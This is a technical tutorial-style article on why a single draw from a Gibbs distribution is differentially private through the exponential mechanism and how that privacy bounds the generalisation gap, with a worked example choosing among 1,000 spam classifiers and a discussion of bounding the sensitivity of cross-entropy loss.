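# Differential privacy of Gibbs sampling through the exponential mechanism, and the generalisation bounds that follow from it

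## What a Gibbs distribution, differential privacy and a generalisation gap are

A learning algorithm can pick its predictor at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training error rises, instead of always returning the one with the fewest training errors. This is a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe how particles spread over states of different energy. Unless the exponential is very steep, replacing one data point barely changes the probability of any outcome. Computer scientists devised this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. It also limits overfitting. On average, the training error of a privately chosen predictor cannot be far below its error on new data. The difference between the two errors is called the generalisation gap, and its average has an upper bound that can be calculated from the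 temperature of the Gibbs distribution and the number of data points.

### Risk and the generalisation gap

The learner receives a sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ of $n$ independent draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that nobody knows. In classification each $z_i$ is an object with its label, say an email marked as spam or not. A hypothesis $h$ is a candidate predictor, and the loss $\ell(h, z)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scores its error on the data point $z$. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 if $h$ gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Averaging the loss in two ways gives

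$$L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h, z_i), \qquad L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h, z)].$$

$L_S(h)$ is the empirical risk, or training error. $L(h)$ is the true risk, the expected loss on a fresh data point. People who deploy a predictor care about the true risk but can compute only the empirical one. The generalisation gap is $L(h) - L_S(h)$ for the hypothesis that the learner outputs. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, call this the generalisation error.

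With enough data, the gap is probably small for a hypothesis fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, the probability that $L_S(h)$ and $L(h)$ differ by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2n\tau^2}$. With 10,000 data points and $\tau = 0.02$, this bound is about 0.0007. But the inequality requires $h$ to be independent of $S$, so it does not apply directly when a learner uses $S$ to choose $h$.

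Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that every classifier has a true risk of 0.5, and suppose 1,000 classifiers make their mistakes independently. The lowest training error among them will be about 0.34 on 100 data points and about 0.484 on 10,000. Both are below 0.5 only by chance, since all 1,000 classifiers are equally useless. The problem is worse with richer sets of hypotheses. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil note in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) that modern learners can reach very small training errors even on random labels.

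A held-out test set stops helping once people also use it to choose models. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of competitions run by the company Kaggle. Entrants repeatedly submit models and see each one's score on the same hidden test set. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on data not used earlier in the competition, which often reveals substantial overfitting to the test set.

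### The Gibbs distribution

A Gibbs learner starts from a base measure $P$, a distribution over hypotheses that someone fixes without looking at the data. (Many authors call it the prior.) It then reweights $P$ by training error:

$$G_\beta(h) = \frac{P(h)\, e^{-\beta L_S(h)}}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\, e^{-\beta L_S(h')}}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to 1, and with a continuum of hypotheses an integral replaces the sum. The inverse temperature $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low training error. The exponent usually contains the empirical risk, but any score can take its place.

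An example with three hypotheses shows how $\beta$ works. Their training errors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the base measure gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst hypothesis starts out as the most probable.

| $\beta$ | $h_1$ (error 0.10) | $h_2$ (error 0.20) | $h_3$ (error 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.322 | 0.440 |
| 10 | 0.597 | 0.329 | 0.074 |
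| 100 | 0.99993 | 0.00007 | below $10^{-12}$ |

At $\beta = 0$ the data have no influence and the Gibbs distribution equals the base measure. At $\beta = 100$ the learner almost always outputs the hypothesis that fits best. The probabilities depend only on differences in training error, because adding the same constant to all three errors multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

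The vocabulary comes from physics. In a gas at temperature $T$, a particle occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/(k_B T)}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Training error plays the part of energy and $\beta$ the part of $1/(k_B T)$, so a large $\beta$ means a low temperature. As Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, explain, near absolute zero particles settle in the lowest-energy state, and at very high temperature every state is equally likely. They also recall that the Gibbs measure minimises free energy, which is the expected energy minus $k_B T$ times the entropy of the distribution. The learning version is that, for $\beta > 0$, $G_\beta$ minimises

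$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

over all distributions $Q$ on hypotheses. Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the relative entropy, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of $Q(h)/P(h)$. A Gibbs learner therefore trades fit to the sample against distance from the base measure, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate.

### Differential privacy

Two samples $S$ and $S'$ are neighbours if they have the same length and differ in one data point. This is the replace-one relation that Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, also use; other authors add or remove a point, which alters some constants. A randomised learner $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $S, S'$ and every set $O$ of outputs,

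$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in O].$$

Since $S$ and $S'$ can swap places, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. The logarithm of that ratio for a single output is the privacy loss (for continuous outputs, densities replace probabilities). The definition does not involve the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) stress in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbours, whereas learning has to succeed on random draws from $\mathcal{D}$.

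No learner that always returns the best-fitting hypothesis can meet this condition if one data point can change which hypothesis that is. The privacy blogger Ted, in *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, gives an example with a readers' poll. One book has 50 votes and two rivals have 49. Publishing the winner looks harmless, but if one more voter turns up and backs a rival, the two books tie, and that rival's chance of winning jumps from zero to one half. No finite factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ connects zero to one half. (His example adds a voter, but replacing one causes the same trouble.)

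Ted interprets $\varepsilon$ in terms of betting odds. Suppose an observer knows every data point except one and thinks two candidates for the missing point are equally likely. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $e^{\varepsilon} \approx 1.105$, so seeing the output can move the observer's odds from 1:1 to at most 1.105:1. The observer's confidence in either candidate can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%.

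An algorithm under this restriction can still learn, because the restriction loosens quickly as samples differ in more points. Turning one sample into another that differs in $k$ points takes $k$ replacements, so the permitted factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For two samples of 10,000 points with nothing in common, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{1000}$, which is effectively no restriction. The output can therefore depend heavily on the sample as a whole even though it depends very little on any single point.

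The condition above is pure privacy. Approximate privacy, or $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, allows some additive slack:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

An algorithm that prints the entire sample with probability $\delta$, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$, so users of approximate privacy keep $\delta$ very small. An exact draw from a Gibbs distribution with a bounded loss satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$.

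### From auctions to statistics

Differential privacy began in 2006, when Dwork, McSherry and colleagues considered a trusted server that computes the true numerical answer to a query about a database and adds random noise before replying. The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature, with deployments at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau.

Noise works for counts and averages. It works badly for choices, and auctions show why. In 2007 McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, studied a seller with an unlimited supply of some good who must set one price. If a hundred buyers will each pay up to ten dollars, a price of ten dollars sells to all of them and a price of ten dollars and one cent sells to nobody, so even a little noise on the best price can wipe out the revenue. Their answer, the exponential mechanism,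 randomises the selection and leaves the candidates alone. In its usual modern form it outputs candidate $r$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, q(r)}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where $q(r)$ is a score, higher being better, and $\Delta$ is the sensitivity: the most that replacing one participant's data can change the score of any candidate. A ruinous price stays improbable even when it sits right beside an excellent one. The motive was only partly secrecy. If one bidder's report hardly affects the outcome, that bidder has little to gain by lying.

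With $q(r) = -L_S(h)$ and $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\Delta)$, the exponential mechanism is the Gibbs distribution with a uniform base measure. Huang and Kannan compare the two formulas but caution that more entropy in the output does not necessarily mean more privacy.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues applied the exponential mechanism to learning a year after the auction paper. Their generic learner scores each hypothesis by the number of training points it misclassifies and draws one with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon n L_S(h)/2}$. They proved that the number of data points required grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as in ordinary learning, although the computation may take exponential time. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) still makes the comparison with ordinary learning, describing the exponential mechanism as a private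 counterpart of empirical risk minimisation, the rule of picking the hypothesis with the lowest training error.

Privacy was the goal in all of this until a group of papers appeared on adaptive data analysis, the practice of choosing the next question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. In their 2015 work on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues proved that if a private algorithm selects a function after looking at the sample, the function's average on the sample is still close to its true expectation with high probability. A weaker version, in which the two are close on average, was already folklore among experts. Neither version needs any assumption about how many functions the algorithm could have selected, whereas classical learning theory measures the richness of the set of hypotheses.

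Privacy limits how far the expected training error can fall below the expected true risk. Suppose the learner is run a second time on a neighbouring sample, with a fresh point in place of one training point $z_i$. In the second run $z_i$ is new data, so the expected loss on it equals the expected true risk. Privacy ensures that the two runs produce nearly the same distribution over hypotheses, so in the first run, where $z_i$ was training data, the expected loss on it can be only slightly lower. The same is true of every other training point, and the training error is the average loss over these points. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) concludes that if an algorithm is private and its answers are accurate for the sample, they are also accurate for the population.

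### A worked case: 1,000 classifiers

Suppose an engineer is using 10,000 labelled emails to choose a spam filter from 1,000 candidate classifiers, all fixed before any data arrived. The loss is the 0–1 loss and the base measure is uniform, so each classifier starts with probability 1/1,000. The engineer draws one classifier from the Gibbs distribution with $\beta = 372$, a value that balances fit to the sample against the strength of the guarantee. The draw is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with $\varepsilon \approx 0.074$.

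At this temperature, a classifier that makes 100 fewer mistakes than another on the 10,000 emails is about 41 times as likely to be chosen. If the best classifier has a training error of 10% and the other 999 all have 11%, the engineer still gets the best one only about 4% of the time, but this rises to nearly 99% if the others have 13%. A single email has far less effect, since one mistake more or fewer changes a classifier's weight, before normalisation, by less than 4%.

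To turn such a draw into a guarantee about new email, the engineer has to do the following.

1. Fix the hypotheses, the base measure and the loss without looking at the sample.
2. Bound the sensitivity $\Delta$ of the score. For an average of losses between 0 and 1 this is easy. For an unbounded loss it may take clipping, or may fail.
3. Choose $\beta$, again without looking at the sample, and work out $\varepsilon$ from $\beta$ and $\Delta$.
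4. Draw $h$ from the Gibbs distribution. With 1,000 classifiers a computer can calculate every probability exactly; with a neural network it can only approximate the draw, and the engineer must account for the error.
5. Convert $\varepsilon$ into a bound on the generalisation gap. The bound may concern the average over many samples and draws, or it may cover a single run except with some small failure probability $\alpha$.
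6. Add the bound to the matching training error, averaged or from the single run, and check that the total is worth having. For the 0–1 loss a bound of 1 or more is empty, and on a balanced two-class problem a bound above 0.5 does not even rule out that the classifier is worse than a coin flip.

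## Why a Gibbs sample is private, and how private it is

One draw from a Gibbs distribution is $2\beta\Delta$-differentially private, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\Delta$ is the sensitivity of the score. McSherry and Talwar proved this in their 2007 auction paper. The proof follows from the definition of sensitivity in a few lines of algebra and assumes nothing about where the data come from.

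### The lemma and its conditions

Dziugaite and Roy give a version that covers a continuum of hypotheses, such as all possible weights of a neural network. Write $q(S, h)$ for the score of hypothesis $h$ on sample $S$, with low scores being good, and let $P$ be the base measure. The lemma has three conditions:

1. The score $q$ is a measurable function.
2. The normalising constant $C_S = \int e^{-\beta q(S,h)}\, P(dh)$ is finite for every sample $S$.
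3. The sensitivity $\Delta = \sup_{S, S'} \sup_h |q(S,h) - q(S',h)|$ is finite, where $S$ and $S'$ range over all pairs of neighbours.

Now take an algorithm that receives $S$ and outputs a single draw from the distribution with density

$$g_S(h) = \frac{e^{-\beta q(S,h)}}{C_S}$$

relative to $P$. By the lemma, this algorithm is $2\beta\Delta$-differentially private.

Measurability makes the integral meaningful, and any score that people use in practice is measurable. The normalising constant $C_S$ is at most 1, and so finite, if $P$ is a probability distribution and the score is never negative. But the lemma also allows base measures with infinite total mass, for which $C_S$ can be infinite. For example, if $P$ is uniform over the whole real line and the score lies between 0 and 1, the exponential weight is at least $e^{-\beta}$ everywhere, so the integral is infinite and there is no distribution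 to draw from. Finite sensitivity is usually the condition that takes work to establish, since a score built from an unbounded loss may not have it.

### The proof

Fix two neighbouring samples $S$ and $S'$ and a hypothesis $h$. The ratio of the two densities at $h$ is

$$\frac{g_S(h)}{g_{S'}(h)} = e^{-\beta\,(q(S,h) - q(S',h))} \cdot \frac{C_{S'}}{C_S}.$$

The exponential on the right is the ratio of the weights of $h$ under the two samples. The two scores differ by at most $\Delta$, so this ratio is at most $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

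To bound the ratio of normalising constants, we apply the same argument to every hypothesis $h'$, which gives $e^{-\beta q(S',h')} \le e^{\beta\Delta}\, e^{-\beta q(S,h')}$. Integrating both sides over $h'$ gives $C_{S'} \le e^{\beta\Delta}\, C_S$, so $C_{S'}/C_S$ is also at most $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

Multiplying the two bounds gives $g_S(h) \le e^{2\beta\Delta}\, g_{S'}(h)$ for every $h$. Integrating over any set $O$ of hypotheses turns this into a statement about probabilities:

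$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in O] = \int_O g_S \, dP \;\le\; e^{2\beta\Delta} \int_O g_{S'} \, dP = e^{2\beta\Delta}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in O].$$

That is the definition of $\varepsilon$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\beta\Delta$.

The bound does not depend on the number of hypotheses or the shape of $P$, so it is the same for three classifiers and for a network with a billion weights. The proof does require $P$ and $\beta$ to be the same for both samples. If the base measure $P$ depended on $S$, the ratio would contain an extra term comparing two different base measures, which the lemma does not bound.

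### An average of bounded losses

In the most common case the score is the empirical risk $L_S(h)$, an average of $n$ losses between 0 and 1. Replacing $z_i$ with $z_i'$ leaves the other $n-1$ terms alone, so

$$L_S(h) - L_{S'}(h) = \frac{\ell(h, z_i) - \ell(h, z_i')}{n}.$$

The numerator lies between $-1$ and 1. Hence $\Delta = 1/n$ and one draw is private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\beta}{n}.$$

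If the losses instead lie in an interval of length $B$, $\varepsilon$ becomes $2\beta B/n$. Dziugaite and Roy note that many earlier papers on the privacy of Bayesian and Gibbs posteriors contain essentially equivalent results.

The engineer with 10,000 emails and $\beta = 372$ therefore gets $\varepsilon = 744/10{,}000 = 0.0744$. Since $e^{0.0744} \approx 1.077$, replacing one email can raise the probability of picking a given classifier by at most 7.7% of its value. About half of this bound comes from the change in the classifier's own weight, and the rest comes from changes in the weights of the other 999 classifiers, which affect the normalising constant.

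At a fixed temperature, more data gives more privacy. With 100,000 emails and the same $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.0074. If $\varepsilon$ is held fixed instead, $\beta$ can grow in proportion to $n$.

Privacy researchers usually fix $\varepsilon$ first and then build a distribution to match. Smith (2023) does this for students in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*. His proof for the usual form of the exponential mechanism produces two factors of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The matching inverse temperature is $\varepsilon/(2\Delta)$, which becomes $\beta = \varepsilon n / 2$ for an average loss. With 10,000 emails, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to $\beta = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ to $\beta = 5{,}000$.

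$\varepsilon$ is the same whether the score is the error rate or the number of mistakes. Counting mistakes multiplies the sensitivity by $n$ and divides the matching inverse temperature by $n$, and $\varepsilon$ depends only on the product of the two. In the running example, each mistake changes the exponent by 0.0372.

### The factor of 2

The proof takes the worst case twice, once for the weight and once for the normalising constant. In general, both worst cases can occur together, or very nearly, so the proof's $\varepsilon$ cannot be reduced by much.

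Suppose all 1,000 classifiers make the same number of mistakes on $S$, so each has probability 0.001. Someone then replaces an email that only classifier 1 labelled correctly with one that only classifier 1 gets wrong. Classifier 1 gains a mistake and the other 999 each lose one. The weight of classifier 1 falls by a factor of $e^{0.0372}$, while the normalising constant rises by almost the same factor. The probability of classifier 1 therefore drops from 0.001 to about 0.000928, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.0743. The lemma's bound is 0.0744, so it can hardly be improved.

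There are two well-known exceptions. In one, the normalising constant does not depend on the data. Smith's example is the Laplace mechanism, which releases a number $f(S)$ with random noise. Its output $y$ has density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|y - f(S)|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is here the sensitivity of $f$. Changing the data shifts this curve without changing the area under it, so only the weight contributes and the factor of 2 disappears. A Gibbs distribution over classifiers rarely has this property, because changing the data does not simply shift the classifiers' errors along a line.

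The other exception arises when neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record and the score is the total loss, $\sum_i \ell(h, z_i)$, with inverse temperature $\lambda$. Adding an email can then raise the score of any hypothesis by up to 1 but cannot lower it. Every weight is therefore multiplied by a factor between $e^{-\lambda}$ and 1, and so is the normalising constant. The probability of $h$ is its weight divided by this constant, so the two changes partly cancel. The ratio of new to old probability stays between $e^{-\lambda}$ and $e^{\lambda}$, which gives $\varepsilon = \lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$.

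The same argument works for any score that moves in only one direction when someone adds a record. *Easy Differentially Private Linear Regression* (2022) drops the factor of 2 this way. Its score is an approximate version of Tukey depth, which measures how central a candidate is among a set of points. The argument does not work for the average loss, because adding an email can raise the average for one classifier and lower it for another.

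The smaller $\varepsilon$ from adding or removing a point does not carry over to a generalisation guarantee. The argument from privacy to generalisation swaps a training point for a fresh one and keeps $n$ fixed, so it needs the replace-one version. A replacement is one removal followed by one addition, and each can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{\lambda}$. In the email example $\lambda = 0.0372$, so the draw is 0.0372-private if neighbours differ by adding or removing an email, and 0.0744-private if they differ by replacing one. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so anyone who uses an $\varepsilon$ from the privacy literature in a generalisation bound should check which definition of neighbour it assumes.

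### The privacy loss lies in a short interval

The lemma limits the size of the privacy loss. For a Gibbs distribution more is true. Taking logarithms in the first line of the proof gives the privacy loss of each hypothesis:

$$f(h) = \ln\frac{g_S(h)}{g_{S'}(h)} = -\beta\,\bigl(q(S,h) - q(S',h)\bigr) + \ln\frac{C_{S'}}{C_S}.$$

The last term is the same for every $h$, and the other lies between $-\beta\Delta$ and $\beta\Delta$. So for any given pair of neighbours, all the values of $f$ lie in an interval of width $2\beta\Delta = \varepsilon$. The definition of $\varepsilon$-privacy alone guarantees only that they lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, an interval twice as wide.

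Durfee and Rogers (2019) named this property bounded range in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, where they designed algorithms for reporting the most popular items in a data set. Bounded range also gives a second proof of the lemma. The interval must contain 0, since otherwise one of the two distributions would give every hypothesis more probability than the other, which is impossible because both sum to 1. An interval of width $\varepsilon$ that contains 0 lies within $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

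In the example where classifier 1 gains a mistake and the rest lose one, the privacy loss is 0.0743 for classifier 1 and about $-0.00007$ for each of the others. The interval has the full width of 0.0744 but lies almost entirely above 0. If 500 classifiers gain a mistake and 500 lose one, the interval is nearly symmetric around 0, and every privacy loss is close to 0.037 or $-0.037$.

Sensitivity is not quite the right quantity for measuring this width. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, replace $2\Delta$ with what they call the range of the score:

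$$R = \sup_{S, S'} \Bigl[\max_h \bigl(q(S,h) - q(S',h)\bigr) - \min_h \bigl(q(S,h) - q(S',h)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The draw is then $\beta R$-private. $R$ is never more than $2\Delta$, and it equals $\Delta$ for the one-directional scores above, so a single formula covers both cases. Dong and colleagues construct an example to show how much sensitivity can overstate the privacy loss. The data set $x$ and the output $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the score is $x + y$, which has sensitivity 1. Adding $10x$ to the score raises the sensitivity to 11 but does not change the output distribution, because $x$ contributes equally to the scores of both outputs. The distribution does not depend on $x$ under either score, so $R = 0$ for both. They found no such scores in the literature. For the 0–1 loss with a varied set of classifiers, $R$ is no improvement on $2\Delta$, since some classifier will usually gain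 a mistake while another loses one.

### Relative entropy between neighbouring outputs

A short interval limits the average privacy loss as well as the largest. If $h$ is drawn from $g_S$, the average of $f(h)$ is the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(g_S \,\|\, g_{S'})$. This average is at most $\varepsilon$ because no value of $f$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. It is in fact of order $\varepsilon^2$, because positive and negative values of $f$ partly cancel.

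Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, derive this from Hoeffding's lemma. That lemma concerns a random variable $X$ that always lies in an interval of width $w$. For every real number $\lambda$,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda X}\bigr] \le \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\lambda^2 w^2}{8}.$$

Take $X = f(h)$ with $h$ drawn from $g_S$, and set $\lambda = -1$. The left-hand side turns out to be 0, because

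$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-f(h)}\bigr] = \int g_S(h)\, \frac{g_{S'}(h)}{g_S(h)}\, P(dh) = \int g_{S'}(h)\, P(dh) = 1.$$

What remains is $0 \le -\mathrm{KL}(g_S \,\|\, g_{S'}) + w^2/8$. With $w = \varepsilon = 2\beta\Delta$ this becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_S \,\|\, g_{S'}) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8} = \frac{(\beta\Delta)^2}{2}.$$

For an arbitrary $\varepsilon$-private algorithm, we can only bound the width by $2\varepsilon$, so the same steps give a bound of $\varepsilon^2/2$, which is four times as large. In the email example, the bound is 0.00069 for the Gibbs sample and 0.0028 for an arbitrary algorithm.

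The two cases with 1,000 classifiers show why relative entropy behaves differently from $\varepsilon$. When only classifier 1 gains a mistake, the largest privacy loss is 0.0743, almost the maximum, but the relative entropy is only about 0.000003 because classifier 1 is drawn once in a thousand times. When the classifiers split 500 to 500, no privacy loss is much above 0.037, but the relative entropy is about 0.0007 and the bound is nearly exact. A Gibbs distribution can have a privacy loss near $\varepsilon$ for a rare output, or losses of about $\varepsilon/2$ in both directions for common ones. Unlike an arbitrary private algorithm, it cannot have losses near $\varepsilon$ in both directions.

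The better constant does not apply to every purely private algorithm, even though, according to a piece of folklore that Dong and colleagues mention, every such algorithm is an exponential mechanism whose score is the logarithm of its own output density. This is because rewriting an algorithm this way can double its parameter. The Laplace mechanism is $\varepsilon$-private, but its privacy loss ranges from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so as an exponential mechanism it has parameter $2\varepsilon$. Putting $2\varepsilon$ into the sharper bound gives $(2\varepsilon)^2/8 = \varepsilon^2/2$ again.

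Hoeffding's lemma is slightly wasteful, and the exact constants are now available. Dong and colleagues calculated the largest relative entropy that bounded range allows:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} + \ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (FORC 2026), proved that the same expression is also the exact constant for zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a relaxed form of privacy that limits a family of divergences including relative entropy. For an arbitrary $\varepsilon$-private algorithm, they quote Steinke's earlier bound of $\varepsilon \tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. Binary randomised response, in which a respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability and falsely otherwise, attains this bound.

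| $\varepsilon$ | Gibbs, $\varepsilon^2/8$ | Gibbs, exact worst case | Any private algorithm, exact worst case | Any private algorithm, $\varepsilon^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0744 | 0.000692 | 0.000692 | 0.00277 | 0.00277 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 2.42 | 4.93 | 12.5 |

For the small $\varepsilon$ in the email example, the simple $\varepsilon^2/8$ is good enough. The exact formulas start to matter when $\varepsilon$ is well above 1. The advantage of Gibbs distributions over other private algorithms also shrinks in that range, from a factor of 4 to about 2 at $\varepsilon = 5$.

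### Outputs that the lemma does not cover

The lemma covers a single exact draw from the Gibbs distribution. Approximate samplers need an allowance for their error. The lemma does not cover publishing the distribution itself, because the list of 1,000 probabilities is a deterministic function of the emails, so no randomness protects them. If the engineer publishes the list, anyone can take the ratio of two probabilities, which is $e^{-0.0372\,d}$, and calculate $d$, the exact difference between the two classifiers' numbers of mistakes. Someone who already knows 9,999 of the emails can subtract their contribution and learn which classifiers did better than others on the last one. Publishing the list is therefore not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$. Other deterministic summaries, such as a majority vote of all the classifiers weighted by their probabilities,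 have the same problem.

For the same reason, the lemma does not cover publishing the training error of the chosen classifier. The generalisation bounds still hold, however, because they require only that the choice of $h$ be private. The engineer may look at $L_S(h)$ afterwards as long as this does not affect the choice.

If we draw $k$ classifiers from the same distribution, the draws are independent given the sample, so their probability ratios multiply and their privacy losses add. This makes the list of $k$ classifiers $k\varepsilon$-private. In general, this pure privacy guarantee cannot be improved much. In the example where only classifier 1 gains a mistake, a list of $k$ copies of classifier 1 has a privacy loss of $0.0743k$. The relative entropies also add, and their sum is at most $k\varepsilon^2/8$.

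Such a list is extremely improbable, and approximate privacy makes use of that. The total privacy loss is a sum of $k$ independent terms, each in an interval of width $\varepsilon$ and each with mean at most $\varepsilon^2/8$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total exceeds

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{k\varepsilon^2}{8} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{k \ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$, so the list is $(\varepsilon', \delta)$-differentially private. Durfee and Rogers proved a bound of this form with $k\varepsilon^2/2$ as the first term, and Dong and colleagues tightened it. For 100 draws in the email example and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon'$ is about 2.0, against 7.4 from simple addition. The corresponding bound for arbitrary private algorithms is about 4.2. With fewer than eight draws, simple addition gives the smaller number.

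The formula still holds if an analyst runs a series of Gibbs draws on the same data and chooses each new score after seeing the earlier outputs. But Dong and colleagues proved that choosing scores this way can lose more privacy than fixing them all in advance. For $\varepsilon$-private algorithms in general there is no such difference, because the worst case is always the symmetric interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With Gibbs draws the interval can sit in different places around 0, and an adversary gains a little by moving it in response to earlier outputs. Dong and colleagues believe the difference is small but do not prove it.

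Making 10 draws and keeping the one with the lowest training error is not $10\varepsilon$-private, because the final choice uses the data again. Suppose there are two classifiers, equally likely under the base measure, and A makes one mistake fewer than B. Each draw gives B with probability 0.49, and B is kept only if all 10 draws give B, which has a probability of about 0.0008. Replacing an email that only A classifies correctly with one that only B classifies correctly makes B better by one mistake. B is then kept unless all 10 draws give A, so its probability rises to about 0.9992. The ratio is over 1,200, whereas $10\varepsilon = 0.744$ would permit a ratio of about 2.1. An engineer who wants a lower training error and a guarantee from this lemma has to raise $\beta$, which also raises $\varepsilon$.

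## Bounding the sensitivity of the score

In the formula $\varepsilon = 2\beta\Delta$, the engineer can choose $\beta$ but has to prove a bound on $\Delta$. If the true sensitivity is ten times the assumed one, the true $\varepsilon$ can be ten times the reported one, and nobody could tell from the output. Measuring $\Delta$ cannot replace the proof, because $\Delta$ is a supremum over every hypothesis and every pair of neighbouring samples, including hypotheses that fit terribly and data points that nobody will ever collect.

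### Losses with a limited range

For an average of losses that lie in a fixed interval of length $L_{\max}$, we already have $\Delta = L_{\max}/n$ and $\varepsilon = 2\beta L_{\max}/n$. The 0–1 loss has $L_{\max} = 1$, but it is awkward for neural networks because it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based samplers get no guidance from it. The usual replacement is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label.

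Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct label probability $p$, the loss is 4.6 at $p = 0.01$ and 13.8 at $p = 10^{-6}$, and some setting of the weights usually makes $p$ smaller still. The sensitivity is therefore infinite, however large the sample.

Privacy fails here even for a coin. Let $p$ be the unknown probability of heads, with a uniform base measure on $[0,1]$, and score each $p$ by its average cross-entropy on 100 tosses. At $\beta = n = 100$, the Gibbs distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Its density is proportional to $(1-p)^{100}$ if all the tosses are tails, and to $p(1-p)^{99}$ if one is heads. After normalisation, the ratio of the first density to the second is $(1-p)/(100p)$. This is about 10 at $p = 0.001$ and about 100 at $p = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior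 Sampling*, get a finite $\varepsilon$ by keeping $p$ away from 0 and 1. This $\varepsilon$ is 9.2 for $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99, and still 1.7 for $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7.

In their work on data-dependent priors, Dziugaite and Roy bounded the loss and left the network alone. A companion paper, Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, gives the formula. Before taking the logarithm, they replace $p$ with

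$$\psi(p) = e^{-L_{\max}} + (1 - 2e^{-L_{\max}})\,p.$$

This maps $[0, 1]$ onto $[e^{-L_{\max}}, 1 - e^{-L_{\max}}]$, so $-\ln \psi(p)$ lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$. They use $L_{\max} = 4$, which keeps $\psi(p)$ between 0.018 and 0.982. With ten classes, they apply the same $\psi$ to the probability of the correct class. The ten transformed values add up to about 1.15, but this does not affect the sensitivity, which depends only on the range of the loss.

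The drawback appears in training. For a two-class network, the table compares the two losses and the size of their gradients with respect to the network's last output before it becomes a probability.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Bounded version | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, bounded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.58 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
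| 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

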